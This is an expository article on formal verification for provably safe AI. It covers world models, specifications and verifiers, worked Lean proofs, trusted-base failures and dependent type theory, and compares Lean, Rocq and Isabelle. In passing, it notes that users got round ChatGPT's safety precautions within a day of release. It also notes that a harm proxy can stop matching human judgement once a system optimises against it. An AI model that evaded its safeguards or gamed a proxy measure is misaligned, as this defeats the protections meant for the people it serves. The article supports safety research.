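# Proof assistants, type theory and formal-methods skills for provably safe AI

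## What a machine-checked safety guarantee consists of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, circuit or other engineered system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and engineers have applied it to compilers and aircraft controllers. Researchers in several AI safety programmes now want to extend it to AI systems. At present, a developer can report that testers found no serious harm. These researchers want a proof that the system stays within stated limits, with a computer checking every step.

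Testing alone cannot give that assurance, because testers may miss an input that causes a failure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated in detail for months before its release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. A good record in use has a similar weakness. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, but that record describes only the roads and drivers it met, and it may stop holding if people start to drive more aggressively around such cars. The paper gave the name *guaranteed-safe AI* to a family of approaches that try to prove that an AI system's effects on the world stay within a stated limit, or that the probability of exceeding the limit is below a stated bound.

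### World model, specification and verifier

A machine-checked safety guarantee has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the environment the system acts in. The *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification, and this evidence holds only relative to the world model.

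Consider a delivery robot that works along a corridor and must never enter the laboratory at the far end. The world model divides the corridor into cells numbered from 0, with the laboratory starting at cell 10. The robot starts in cell 0. At each step it waits, moves back one cell or moves forward one cell, as its deliveries require. Its controller's only safety rule blocks the forward command in cell 9. The specification is that the robot's cell number is always below 10.

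The robot can make infinitely many journeys, so no list of test runs covers them all. A proof can cover them using an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is "the cell number is at most 9". It holds at first because the robot starts in cell 0. Waiting and moving back never raise the number, and a permitted forward move begins in cell 8 or lower, so it ends in cell 9 or lower. The robot therefore never reaches cell 10, however long it runs.

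The invariant also serves as a *certificate*, which is data that lets a simple checker confirm a claim without repeating the search that found it. Someone had to think of "at most 9", but checking it took a few lines of arithmetic. As systems grow, finding a certificate becomes increasingly harder than checking it. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the thesis of a UK government-funded programme on mathematical guarantees, cites Lyapunov functions as the standard example. These are quantities, rather like energy, that can only fall as a system runs, so finding one shows that the system is stable. Writing such a function by hand is hopeless for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but AI can search for one and a small program can check the result.

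Each of the three parts is much harder for a real AI system than for the robot. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution by allowing more behaviour than can occur. The model must also handle uncertainty, whether or not probabilities can be assigned to it. Engineers can write such models by hand for an aircraft's controller, but for systems that deal with people or economies, they may have to learn parts of the model from data.

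Ordinary words are hard to turn into formal specifications. "The cell number stays below 10" is already mathematics, but "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" needs a definition of harm and a detailed account of what happens to people who take the advice. A measurable proxy for harm that matches people's judgements well may stop doing so once a system optimises against it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee they provide, from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). They count only the top three levels as strong. At level 8, the verifier can run for a finite time and report how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct relative to the world model. An outright proof is the case where this bound is zero.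 They think level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because nobody needs to read a proof if they understand the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long.

### From a statement to a kernel check

The program that does this checking is usually part of a *proof assistant*, software in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The main proof assistants here are Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Isabelle. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, and its library, mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

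A short theorem from the textbook *Functional Programming in Lean* shows the whole process. The book defines its own addition function, `plusR`, by two rules: adding 0 to a number *n* gives *n*, and adding *k* + 1 to *n* gives one more than adding *k* to *n*. The first rule covers a 0 on the right, as in *n* + 0. The theorem is that a 0 on the left, as in 0 + *n*, also leaves *n* unchanged.

```
theorem plusR_zero_left (k : Nat) : k = Nat.plusR 0 k := by
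  induction k with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih =>
    unfold Nat.plusR
    rw [← ih]
```

The first line is the statement that every natural number *k* equals `plusR 0 k`. The word `by` opens a list of *tactics*, commands that each build part of a proof automatically. Lean displays what remains to be proved as a list of goals, and a tactic either fails or replaces one goal with zero or more new ones.

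The `induction` tactic splits the statement into two goals. The first is the zero case, `0 = plusR 0 0`. The second is the step from *n* to *n* + 1, where the proof may use the assumption `ih`, that *n* equals `plusR 0 n`. The tactic `rfl` closes the first goal because both sides compute to 0. In the second, `unfold` applies the definition of `plusR` and leaves `n + 1 = plusR 0 n + 1`. The arrow in the last line applies `ih` from right to left, turning `plusR 0 n` into `n`. Both sides are now the same, so no goals remain. Omitting the arrow rewrites in the wrong direction and makes the goal longer, which wastes time but doesn't prove anything false.

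Lean has not yet accepted the proof. The tactics have been building a *proof term*, an expression in Lean's small core language that spells out the entire argument. In that language a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the expression has that type. The term for an induction is long, but the lecture notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* give a one-line example. Given a proof `f` that P implies Q and a proof `p` of P, the theorem concludes Q. Its proof term is `fun f p => f p`, the function that applies `f` to `p`.

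Lean passes the finished term to its *kernel*, the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is accepted. According to the Lean reference manual, an earlier stage translates the user's compact notation into fully explicit terms, and the kernel only applies the rules of the core theory to them. It does not search for proofs or fill gaps. A faulty tactic can produce a bad term, but the kernel should reject it. Rocq has the same design. This design also makes AI-written proofs usable, because people can trust the check without trusting the system that wrote the proof.

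The same tools can prove properties of programs. An example on the Lean website defines a small web service that answers requests for only two addresses, then proves that any address that gets an answer is one of those two. The theorem covers every possible string of characters, whereas a tester could try only some of them.

### Tools that search for the answer themselves

A proof assistant checks a proof of a given statement and either accepts it or reports an error. It can express almost any mathematics, but a person or a program has to supply the proof. Three other kinds of tool accept a narrower range of questions and search for answers automatically.

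An *SMT solver* (short for satisfiability modulo theories) takes a logical formula about things such as numbers or arrays and finds values that make it true, reports that none exist, or sometimes gives no answer. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, by Barrett and Tinelli, describes such solvers as engines inside other verification tools. For the robot, one would ask the solver for a cell number of 9 or less from which a permitted move leads to 10 or more. The answer that no such number exists is the main step of the proof above.

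A *model checker* takes an abstract model of a system and a formula in temporal logic, a language for stating what is always or eventually true. It either confirms that the model satisfies the formula or returns a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks it. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis stress in *Model Checking* that the counterexample is valuable for tracing an error to its source. The robot's model has only ten reachable cells, so a model checker could visit them all without anyone supplying an invariant.

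A *neural network verifier* takes a trained network, a region of possible inputs and a property of the outputs. It returns a proof that the property holds for every input in the region, an input for which it fails, or no verdict if time runs out. A verifier would be needed if the robot used a network to read its position from a camera. Research on *compact proofs* instead aims to prove how well a trained network performs its task overall, with a proof much shorter than one that runs the network on every input.

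Any of these tools can act as the verifier in a guaranteed-safe system, and a large project would combine several. For instance, some SMT solvers can output certificates for a separate program to check.

### How a correct proof can mislead

A proof's *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people claim it means: the kernel, the axioms, the definitions, the specification and the world model.

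Kernels occasionally fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check in the kernel's code, not to a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. The Lean developers had a repair ready an hour after receiving the bug report. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. Since the proof needed a different bug to pass each checker, the incident is a good argument for using more than one checker and keeping them all up to date.

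An added axiom can undermine a guarantee even if the proof assistant has no bugs. A user could add "the robot never enters the laboratory" as an axiom and prove the theorem from it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so this is easy to catch.

No such command exists for the specification. The robot's specification concerns its cell number, which we take to be the cell under its centre. If the robot carries a tray that sticks out by more than a cell, the tray is in the laboratory when the robot stops in cell 9, yet the theorem is still true. The specification also omits the robot's purpose, so a robot that never leaves cell 0 satisfies it. Mathematicians face the same danger with far simpler statements. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, gives a two-line version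 of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false.

Suppose the specification is right but the world model is wrong. In the model, each forward command moves the robot exactly one cell. On a wet floor the wheels slip, and a command given in cell 8 carries the robot two cells, into cell 10. The controller obeyed its rule and the proof has no faulty step, but the proof applies only to a dry corridor.

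A more cautious model would let each forward command move the robot either one cell or two. The old proof then fails, as it should, and any of the tools above would identify cell 8 as the problem. If the controller also blocks forward moves in cell 8, the proof works again, but the robot sometimes stops short of its last delivery. A model that lets a passer-by shove the robot any distance at any moment is too cautious, because no controller could then keep the robot out of the laboratory.

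Small errors in a model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system complies. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. A guarantee over many steps therefore needs a very accurate model, and a proof assistant cannot supply the estimate of ε.

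Critics of the approach doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would be evidence that accurate models are possible. The first reply is sound. The second is not enough for the framework, because people must also be able to inspect the model, and they concede that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy for intelligibility. They propose that the model allow a range of human behaviour and that the proof cover all of it, but this brings back the problem of the passer-by.

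Even for ordinary software, the proof usually leaves out part of the real system. According to the blog post *who watches the watchers*, automated testing of a Lean-verified compression library found two bugs in April 2026. One was in the library's archive parser, and the other was in Lean's runtime, which compiled Lean programs depend on. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the runtime bug.

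### The work involved

Producing a guarantee of this kind takes five sorts of work: modelling the world, writing specifications, finding proofs, building tools and auditing the results.

Whoever models the robot's world must know about floors, wheels and the people who use the corridor, and decide which of their effects to include. The specification writer must turn "keep out of the laboratory" into a claim about the whole robot, including its tray. For systems that put the public at risk, someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave that decision to collective deliberation.

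Finding proofs means supplying the invariants, certificates and tactics. This used to take most of the labour, and it is the job AI has changed most. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for which AI had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

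Tool-builders write the kernels, solvers and libraries, along with languages for systems that mix software, physical machinery and neural networks. Ammann argues that proof assistants built for human users now need to be redesigned for use by many AI agents working in parallel.

Auditors check whether the finished theorem is about the right thing. Ammann expects this work to matter more as machines write more of the proofs, because "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". An auditor of the corridor proof could let the kernel check the invariant and spend the time measuring the tray, reading the rule for cell 9 and asking what happens when somebody mops the floor.

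## How much dependent type theory a proof-assistant user needs

Lean and Rocq check a proof by checking types, and they allow *dependent types*, which are types that depend on values. For example, the type of lists of length *n* depends on the number *n*. Dependent type theory is the set of rules for forming these types and the expressions that belong to them. Isabelle/HOL, the standard version of Isabelle, has no dependent types.

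Proving a theorem about existing definitions in Lean takes very little knowledge of dependent type theory, as experienced users usually tell newcomers. Writing new definitions takes more, and a safety proof needs many of them, because no library defines the robot, its corridor or its controller.

### Five ideas behind the notation

*Propositions as types* is the principle, met above, that a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair of proofs, so swapping the pair proves "Q and P":

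```
example (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

`Prop` is the type of statements. Writing `h : P ∧ Q` means that `h` is a proof of P and Q, and writing `n : Nat` means that `n` is a natural number. Timothy Chow, answering a beginner's question in Nguyễn (2025), *Background needed for type theories, history and its use*, explains that Lean checks both with the same type-checking algorithm.

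A *dependent function type* lets the type of a function's result depend on the value of its argument. The function below takes a number *n* and returns a sequence of exactly *n* zeros:

```
def zeros : (n : Nat) → Vector Nat n :=
  fun n => Vector.replicate n 0
```

"For all" works the same way. A proof that every *n* has some property is a function that takes *n* and returns a proof for that *n*.

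An *inductive type* consists of whatever a fixed list of constructors can build. The robot's commands form a small one:

```
inductive Move where
  | wait | back | forward
```

The natural numbers are an inductive type with two constructors: zero, and the successor of a number already built. Proof by induction comes from these constructors, with one case for each. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Basic Propositions*, "and", "or" and "there exists" are inductive types too.

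*Universes* are types whose members are themselves types:

```
#check (Nat : Type)
#check (Type : Type 1)
```

The hierarchy has no top. No universe contains itself, which blocks Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Mathematicians who prefer sets lose nothing by using this kind of type theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into it and, with some extra axioms about very large sets, translates the type theory back into set theory.

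A *type class* is a package of operations, often with laws they obey, that Lean finds automatically for each type:

```
def double {α : Type} [Add α] (x : α) : α :=
  x + x
```

The square brackets make Lean search for an addition on the type `α`. The function therefore works for integers and matrices, and produces an error for a type that has no addition.

### Equality by computation and equality by proof

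Equality causes most of the trouble. The course notes in Imperial College London's *Equality* distinguish three kinds, which come apart even for adding zero to a variable *n*:

| Equality | Test | `n + 0` and `n` | `0 + n` and `n` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | The expressions look identical | Not equal | Not equal |
| Definitional | Both compute to the same expression | Equal | Not equal |
| Propositional | Somebody can prove the equation | Equal | Equal |

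Lean's own addition follows the same two rules as `plusR`, which recurse on the right-hand number. In 0 + *n* that number is a variable, neither zero nor a successor, so neither rule applies and the computation stops. This is why the theorem about `plusR` needed induction. With a specific number on the right, the rules do apply, so 0 + 3 computes to 3.

Rocq's standard definition recurses on the left-hand number instead, so 0 + *n* computes to *n*, while proving *n* + 0 = *n* requires induction. The choice makes no mathematical difference. For real numbers, which Lean builds in a more complicated way, neither equation holds by computation.

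Tactics differ in which statements they treat as equal. Suppose `h` is a proof of `x + 0 = y` and the goal is `x = y`. The tactic `exact h` succeeds because the two statements agree after computation. But `rw [h]` fails because it searches the goal for the literal text `x + 0`.

With plain numbers, the remedy is a one-line lemma. The cost rises when the number sits inside a type:

```
example (n : Nat) (v : Vector Nat (n + 0)) : Vector Nat n := v
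example (n : Nat) (v : Vector Nat (0 + n)) : Vector Nat n := v
```

Lean accepts the first line and rejects the second with a type mismatch. Joining two sequences adds their lengths, so putting an empty sequence after `v` gives length *n* + 0, and putting it in front gives 0 + *n*. Lean users can state that `v` followed by an empty sequence equals `v`, but the same statement with the empty sequence in front is a type error, so they can't begin to prove it. In Rocq, the problem occurs when the empty sequence comes after `v`.

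A checker that treated all provably equal lengths as the same would avoid this, but it would have to decide arbitrary equations, which no algorithm can do. Paulson recalls in *Why not just use Lean?* that around 1990 researchers settled for definitional equality so that type checking would always finish. As a result, the types T(*N* + 1) and T(1 + *N*) differ.

Users can work around this type mismatch in a few ways. They can convert a sequence from one type to the other by supplying a proof that 0 + *n* = *n*, but the conversion stays in the expression and they have to handle it in every later lemma. Sometimes they can reorder a definition so that the lengths match by computation. Most often they use an ordinary list, whose type doesn't include its length, and prove the length as a separate theorem. They can then state that appending a list to the empty list gives the same list, without using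 0 + *n* = *n* to convert between types.

In *Pinpointing the Learning Obstacles of an Interactive Theorem Prover*, Juhošová, Zaidman and Cockx show a function that fetches an element from a sequence whose type includes its length. The type rules out an index beyond the end, so the function always returns an element. Ordinary lists don't have their length in the type, so their version of the function has to allow for a "nothing found" result, which every caller has to handle.

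Backx, Juhošová and colleagues (2026), in *Programs and Proofs in Practice*, watched people make this choice. They gave three experienced users and four students of Agda, another dependently typed proof assistant, up to an hour to write a program that decides whether a move leaves a Sudoku valid. Some of the experienced users wrote "no duplicates" into the type of Sudoku grids. They then could not apply a move before testing it, because the type could not represent an invalid grid. Most participants ended with a plain grid and a separate validity test. The students, after two weeks of Agda, used almost no dependent types and got further than the experts. This is limited evidence, since the study had only seven people and one short task, and the experts were planning for later verification, which did not help them within the hour. Still, someone modelling a system that can fail could easily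 repeat the mistake of choosing a type that excludes invalid states.

### Isabelle/HOL as the alternative

Isabelle/HOL takes the separate-theorem approach throughout. Its types cannot depend on numbers, so "this list has length *n*" is always a statement to assume or prove. Paulson, who created Isabelle, counts this as an advantage because users encounter no universe levels and "none of the quirks that trap beginners". He adds that even Lean's mathlib and Rocq's Mathematical Components library discourage dependent types.

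Much work has been done this way. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) puts Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs at 4.8 million lines, compared with 1.9 million for mathlib at the time. About half the archive's articles analyse or verify algorithms. Paulson concedes that in 2017 he would have been more cautious about which mathematics Isabelle could handle. He and his colleagues then found that the trick was "to stop forcing everything to be a type". For example, a user can describe a structure as a set satisfying certain conditions, without giving it its own type.

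Michael Rothgang, who co-wrote *Growing Mathlib*, calls dependent types "absolutely necessary" for formalizing differential or algebraic geometry. He was writing about Lean, where mathematicians normally make each structure a type, in a discussion opened by Cha (2025), *would mathlib users need to learn type theory at some point?* The two positions are compatible if the need comes from Lean's way of organising mathematics. Isabelle users still work with inductive types and type classes, and still have to read statements carefully.

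### What four kinds of work require

Reading a statement takes little theory, but mistakes at this level produce no error message. The reader must know what each variable's type allows and which assumptions the square brackets bring in. Universe levels rarely matter. Consider this possible version of the corridor theorem:

```
theorem safe (p : Fin 10) : p.val < 10 :=
  p.isLt
```

`Fin 10` is the type of natural numbers below 10. The theorem is true, but it would hold even for a controller with no safety rule, because a model that stores the robot's position in this type cannot represent the laboratory. Addition in `Fin 10` also wraps round, so a forward move from cell 9 would put the robot back in cell 0.

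Subtraction can mislead users in a similar way. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so "the remaining distance is never negative" is true whatever the robot does. Baanen and colleagues describe using this subtraction by accident as a common mistake, and mathlib has a prototype tool that flags it. Isabelle defines subtraction on natural numbers the same way.

Proving with tactics requires induction, a working understanding of definitional equality and enough knowledge of type classes to see why a search failed. For *QED in Context*, Shi, Torczon and colleagues (2025) observed 15 Rocq users and 15 Lean users for about an hour each. Eighteen had clear trouble giving a tactic in the right form, and eleven complained about an error message. One Rocq user, who needed to replace *n* − 0 with *n*, got by with trial and error instead of theory. The `change` tactic, which works only when the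 two terms are definitionally equal, failed three times. `replace`, which lets the user prove the equation instead, worked after 30 seconds, and finding a tactic for that proof took another 40 seconds.

Users who don't know dependent type theory have more trouble with the message "motive is not type correct". To replace *a* by *b*, `rw` turns the goal into a function of *a*, called the motive, and applies it to *b*. If the goal contains a sequence whose type mentions *a*, the sequence no longer has the type the goal requires once *a* changes, so the function fails to type-check. A mathematician in the study who got this message was "never really sure how to deal with" it and found a workaround by experimenting.

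Some obstacles come from the tools. *A Novice-Friendly Induction Tactic for Lean* (2020) describes a proof about members of `Fin 0`. This type has no members, so there should be nothing left to prove. The standard induction tactics of Lean and Rocq at the time discarded the 0 and left the user to prove a falsehood from no assumptions, so the paper introduced a better tactic.

Designing a library requires everything covered so far, including universes. The designer also has to decide how readily Lean unfolds each definition. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0* (2026) gives the example of defining `x` as 5. The tactic `rfl` then proves `x = 5`, but `simp` makes no progress, because it unfolds only definitions that their author has marked `reducible`. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) turned on stricter checks of this kind by default, and its release notes describe this as the change most likely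 to need attention when people port old code.

Type classes involve larger design decisions. Mathlib used to have a single class for each combination of algebra and order, such as ordered commutative monoids (sets with a well-behaved addition and an order). Each new algebraic notion therefore needed a class for every notion of order, and a search for plain addition also went through the ordered structures. Baanen and colleagues report that splitting these classes into separate algebraic and order parts cut class search time by 20 per cent and sped up compilation of the whole library by 6 per cent. A designer who does not understand class search can write a class that works but slows down other users' proofs.

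Definitions also depend on one another in ways their users cannot see. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) measures how many layers Lean may have to unfold to reach the bottom of an ordinary definition. The median is 7 and the maximum is 60. A change in any layer can break the type-checking of results that never mention it. Universe levels can also cause hidden mismatches. The Lean manual shows two copies of a function that take the same argument and return the same type but do not match because their universe levels differ. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (2025) offers no general rules for such design choices and says designers develop an intuition through experience.

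Working on a kernel requires the theory in full. The list in ammkrn, *Type Checking in Lean 4*, includes type inference, computation, definitional equality, universe levels and the checking of inductive types. One rule for inductive types shows what depends on this:

```
inductive Bad where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
```

Lean rejects this definition because `Bad` appears as the input of a function inside its own constructor, which breaks the rule of *strict positivity*. If Lean accepted it, one could define a function *f* from `Bad` to `False` by *f*(mk *g*) = *g*(mk *g*). Then mk *f* would be a member of `Bad`, and *f*(mk *f*) would be a proof of `False`, from which every statement follows, including every safety theorem. A library designer who sees this error has to fix the definition, while a kernel author who left out the check would create a soundness bug like the one in July 2026.

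### Whether users can ignore the theory

Four arguments support the claim that users can ignore type theory: tactics hide the theory, foundations rarely matter in ordinary mathematics, users can learn a missing piece when an error shows they need it, and beginners struggle mainly with other things.

Tactics hide much of the type theory. *Learning how to Prove* (2018), a report on teaching with Rocq, notes that users can build proofs step by step without knowing that theorems are types. It also records the objection that students may succeed by "formal hacking" without understanding their proofs. Two people in Cha's discussion had that experience, including Cha, who finished the Natural Number Game, a popular introduction to Lean, and felt he did not know exactly what his tactics were doing. The kernel checks the result, so formal hacking does harm in a safety proof only if the same person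 cannot say what the theorem means.

Kevin Buzzard, who teaches Lean at Imperial College London, wrote in a reply in Zhou (2025), *How much lean is necessary for Mathlib?*, that using mathlib takes no serious type theory, just as proving theorems on paper takes no serious set theory. Riccardo Brasca went further in Nguyễn's discussion, saying that for calculus or linear algebra "you can completely ignore type theory". But Buzzard also says he learned his type theory from the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean*, so his "no serious type theory" still includes a textbook's worth. The analogy is also imperfect because type theory can stop a user from replacing *n* + 1 with 1 + *n*, which set theory never does.

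Rothgang makes the best case for learning as one goes. He uses Lean daily, did not know about strict positivity, and thinks access to people who can help matters much more than studying the theory first. This approach works when Lean reports a problem, but not for the `Fin 10` theorem, which compiles. It also suits people who can put off writing definitions. David Ledvinka, in Zhou's discussion, says that good definitions need more type theory than proofs do, and advises newcomers to begin with results that need no new definitions. Somebody modelling an AI system and its surroundings will soon need to write new definitions.

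Juhošová and colleagues surveyed 41 computer science students who had spent about 20 hours on Agda. Of the 99 valid obstacles the students listed, 21 concerned the theory and 45 concerned installation, editors, documentation and error messages. The students also rated the second group as more severe on average. This suggests that tools hinder beginners more than theory does, but the counts overstate the difference. Unclear error messages had a mean severity of 7.08 out of 10, against about 5 for the theory, and the researchers note that understanding the messages often takes theoretical knowledge, so the count for tools includes some of the theory's difficulty. The findings may not generalize, because the students came from a single course, fewer than a fifth of those enrolled answered, and Agda users usually write proof terms directly, without tactics to hide them.

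Better error messages reduce how much type theory a user needs. Khakimova, Juhošová and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Interactive Theorem Prover Error Messages with Hints*, gave new Agda users short programs with one error each. Correct hints in the error messages could raise the success rate and shorten the time to a fix, while incorrect hints had no significant effect on either.

On this evidence, the claim holds for tactic proofs about definitions that experts have already built. It extends only partly to reading those definitions and does not extend to designing them.

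### What AI assistance changes

AI reduces the need for theory most at the level of tactics. One student whom Backx and colleagues interviewed already used AI tools to explain Agda's errors. An AI prover that can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem can also resolve a mismatch between 0 + *n* and *n*, and the kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces.

The best user study so far predates such systems. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave seven people with at least basic Lean six problems each and allowed AI tools on three. A result counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. Access to tools raised the probability of success by 0.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The participant who relied on AI most heavily had limited experience of Lean and mathematics and solved only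 one problem. One person using tools from before the spread of coding agents is weak evidence about late 2026. Today's systems would probably have produced far more proofs that compile, but that participant might still not have been able to tell a right statement from a wrong one.

*LeanSide* (2026) lets students write proofs in ordinary language and hides the Lean code unless they open it. The system translates each step into Lean, translates the Lean back into English beside the step, and shows a green mark when Lean has verified the step. This is a strong argument that users need no type theory for exercises.

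The kernel does not check the English translation of a theorem, though. A careful translation of the `Fin 10` theorem would be "every whole number from 0 to 9 is less than 10", which most readers would see has nothing to do with a robot. A looser translation, "the robot's position is always below 10", matches what the customer asked for, and only someone who can read `p : Fin 10` can tell that it is wrong.

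## Choosing between Lean, Rocq and Isabelle

A team picks its proof assistant before writing any definitions, and changing later means rewriting the definitions, the proofs and the tools around them. The choice usually depends more on what the team can reuse than on the logic, since all three systems can express the corridor theorem and its proof.

### What each system offers

Each community counts its own work, and the counts were made at different dates. The Isabelle figures below and the tally of 100 well-known theorems come from *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, a talk by Eberl, one of the archive's editors. The mathlib figures come from Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* and van Doorn's *2 million* (2025). The number of Lean installations comes from a talk by Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit organisation that develops Lean. The Rocq website lists the Rocq packages.

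| | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Dependent types, classical in practice | Dependent types, constructive by tradition | Higher-order logic, no dependent types |
| Automation | `grind` | Tactics for particular subjects, such as `lia` | sledgehammer |
| Libraries | Mathlib: 285,000 theorems (2026), 2 million lines (October 2025) | 565 separate packages (May 2026) | Archive: 300,000 lemmas, 5.3 million lines (September 2025) |
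| Of 100 well-known theorems (September 2025) | 82 | 79 | 92 |
| Verified software | SymCrypt, SampCert | CompCert, Bedrock | seL4 |
| Route for code | Aeneas, from Rust | Extraction of programs from Rocq | AutoCorres2, from C |
| People | 770 mathlib contributors, 250,000 installations (2026) | No central count | 566 archive authors (September 2025) |

The archive is longer than mathlib but has about as many theorems. Eberl adds that most of the archive's entries are not used by any other entry, whereas mathlib's reviewers maintain it as a single connected library. Rocq's packages combined are larger than either, but many duplicate one another or are incompatible.

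All three systems have libraries for probability, analysis and linear algebra. Analysis is the largest part of Isabelle's own mathematical library, at 176,000 lines. SampCert, a verified Lean library for adding random noise to private data, uses Fourier analysis from mathlib to prove its samplers correct. Rocq's Mathematical Components library is strongest in algebra, and its team also maintains a package on when systems of linear equations have solutions. The 100-theorem tally is a poor guide for a safety project because it covers famous results in pure mathematics.

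In Rocq's constructive tradition, a proof that something exists must give a method for building it. This suits programming, because Rocq can extract a runnable program from such a proof. Paulson thinks the same tradition held Rocq back among mathematicians, who reason classically, and led them to choose Lean instead.

He also rates Isabelle's automation as the best anywhere. Sledgehammer sends the current goal, with library theorems that look relevant, to several external provers and turns any proof they find into a short Isabelle proof. Lean's `grind` is newer, dating to August 2025 according to Lean FRO's *About* page. It works somewhat like an SMT solver, collecting known facts, merging terms it can show to be equal, and calling procedures for integer arithmetic and polynomial equations.

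For software, the choice depends heavily on how the code gets into the proof assistant. Isabelle users can import C through AutoCorres2, a tool in the Archive of Formal Proofs. Rocq users often write the program in Rocq itself. OCaml's *package rocq-prover* page lists CompCert, a verified C compiler, and Bedrock, a library for low-level programs, among Rocq's typical applications. Lean users can translate Rust with Aeneas, as Microsoft does for its cryptographic library SymCrypt. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a version of this route that uses AI. A tool translates production Rust into Lean, existing libraries supply the specifications, and AI provers write the proofs for Lean to check.

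Every such translator becomes part of the trusted base. SampCert uses its own extractor instead of the Lean compiler, so its users have to trust that extractor.

Lean's tools for verifying code are less mature than its support for mathematics. Lean FRO concedes that neither Rocq nor Lean can yet generate verification conditions, the logical statements that must hold for a program to meet its specification, at scale. It aims to fix this with SymM, a new framework for writing tactics. On a test program of up to 1,000 repeated steps, SymM's running time grew linearly with the number of steps, while that of Lean's ordinary tactics grew faster. Velvet, a program verifier built in Lean, used to run about three times slower than Dafny, an established stand-alone verifier. In preliminary results after moving to SymM, Velvet beat Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

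AI laboratories have concentrated on Lean. A 2025 award citation quoted by Lean FRO calls it "the de facto choice for AI-based systems of mathematical reasoning", and the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is in Lean. Lean users therefore tend to get new AI provers first, and each AI-written library adds training data. Lean is not easier for language models in every respect, however. *ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) tested five models on translating theorem statements between systems. Isabelle accepted 17.6 per cent of the translations from Lean, while Lean accepted only 4.3 per cent of those from Isabelle. But Isabelle was the hardest target for complete proofs.

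The count of 250,000 Lean installations comes from two extension stores for code editors and overstates the number of active users, because one person can install it several times. Still, Lean has 20 paid engineers, while Isabelle's funding is uncertain. Eberl reports that Paulson and Tobias Nipkow have retired, and that Nipkow's group in Munich, which houses the archive's test servers, will soon dissolve with no agreement on who will pay for the infrastructure. But the archive is unusually well maintained. A developer whose change to Isabelle breaks an entry has to repair that entry, usually within a week or two. This rule would benefit a safety proof that must last for years, provided the archive survives.

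### Paulson's case against defaulting to Lean

In April 2026 Paulson objected that anyone proposing to formalise mathematics now has to explain why they are not using Lean. He rejected the claim that Lean made this work possible. The AUTOMATH system of 1968 already had most of the ingredients, and by 1977 one of its users had constructed the complex numbers from pure logic. By 2014 users of Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, a relative of Isabelle, had formalised proofs of the four colour theorem, the odd order theorem and the Kepler conjecture.

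He also favors Isabelle for its automation, its lack of dependent types and its readable proofs. An Isabelle proof usually states its intermediate claims in the text, so a reader can follow the argument without running the proof. Lean supports this style too, but he thinks its users don't yet take advantage of it. In his experience, AI-written Isabelle proofs are messy but legible, and sledgehammer makes them easy to tidy.

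Paulson concedes that a team should use Lean if its colleagues know Lean and Lean's libraries contain its prerequisites. By late 2026 that exception covers many teams, and the attention of AI laboratories is extending it to more.

Legibility also matters less if, as Dalrymple and colleagues hold, nobody needs to read a proof that a trusted program has checked. But a person or an AI may still have to repair the proof. If the robot's controller changes, the broken step is easier to find in a proof that states its intermediate claims. On automation, Lean FRO agrees with Paulson that AI provers don't make tools like sledgehammer redundant, because better tactics shorten proofs and make AI provers more powerful. It is trying to close the automation gap with `grind`.

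Paulson's argument against requiring everyone to use Lean is good, but it is a weaker reason to start a new project in Isabelle when the team has no Isabelle experience and the archive has nothing to build on.

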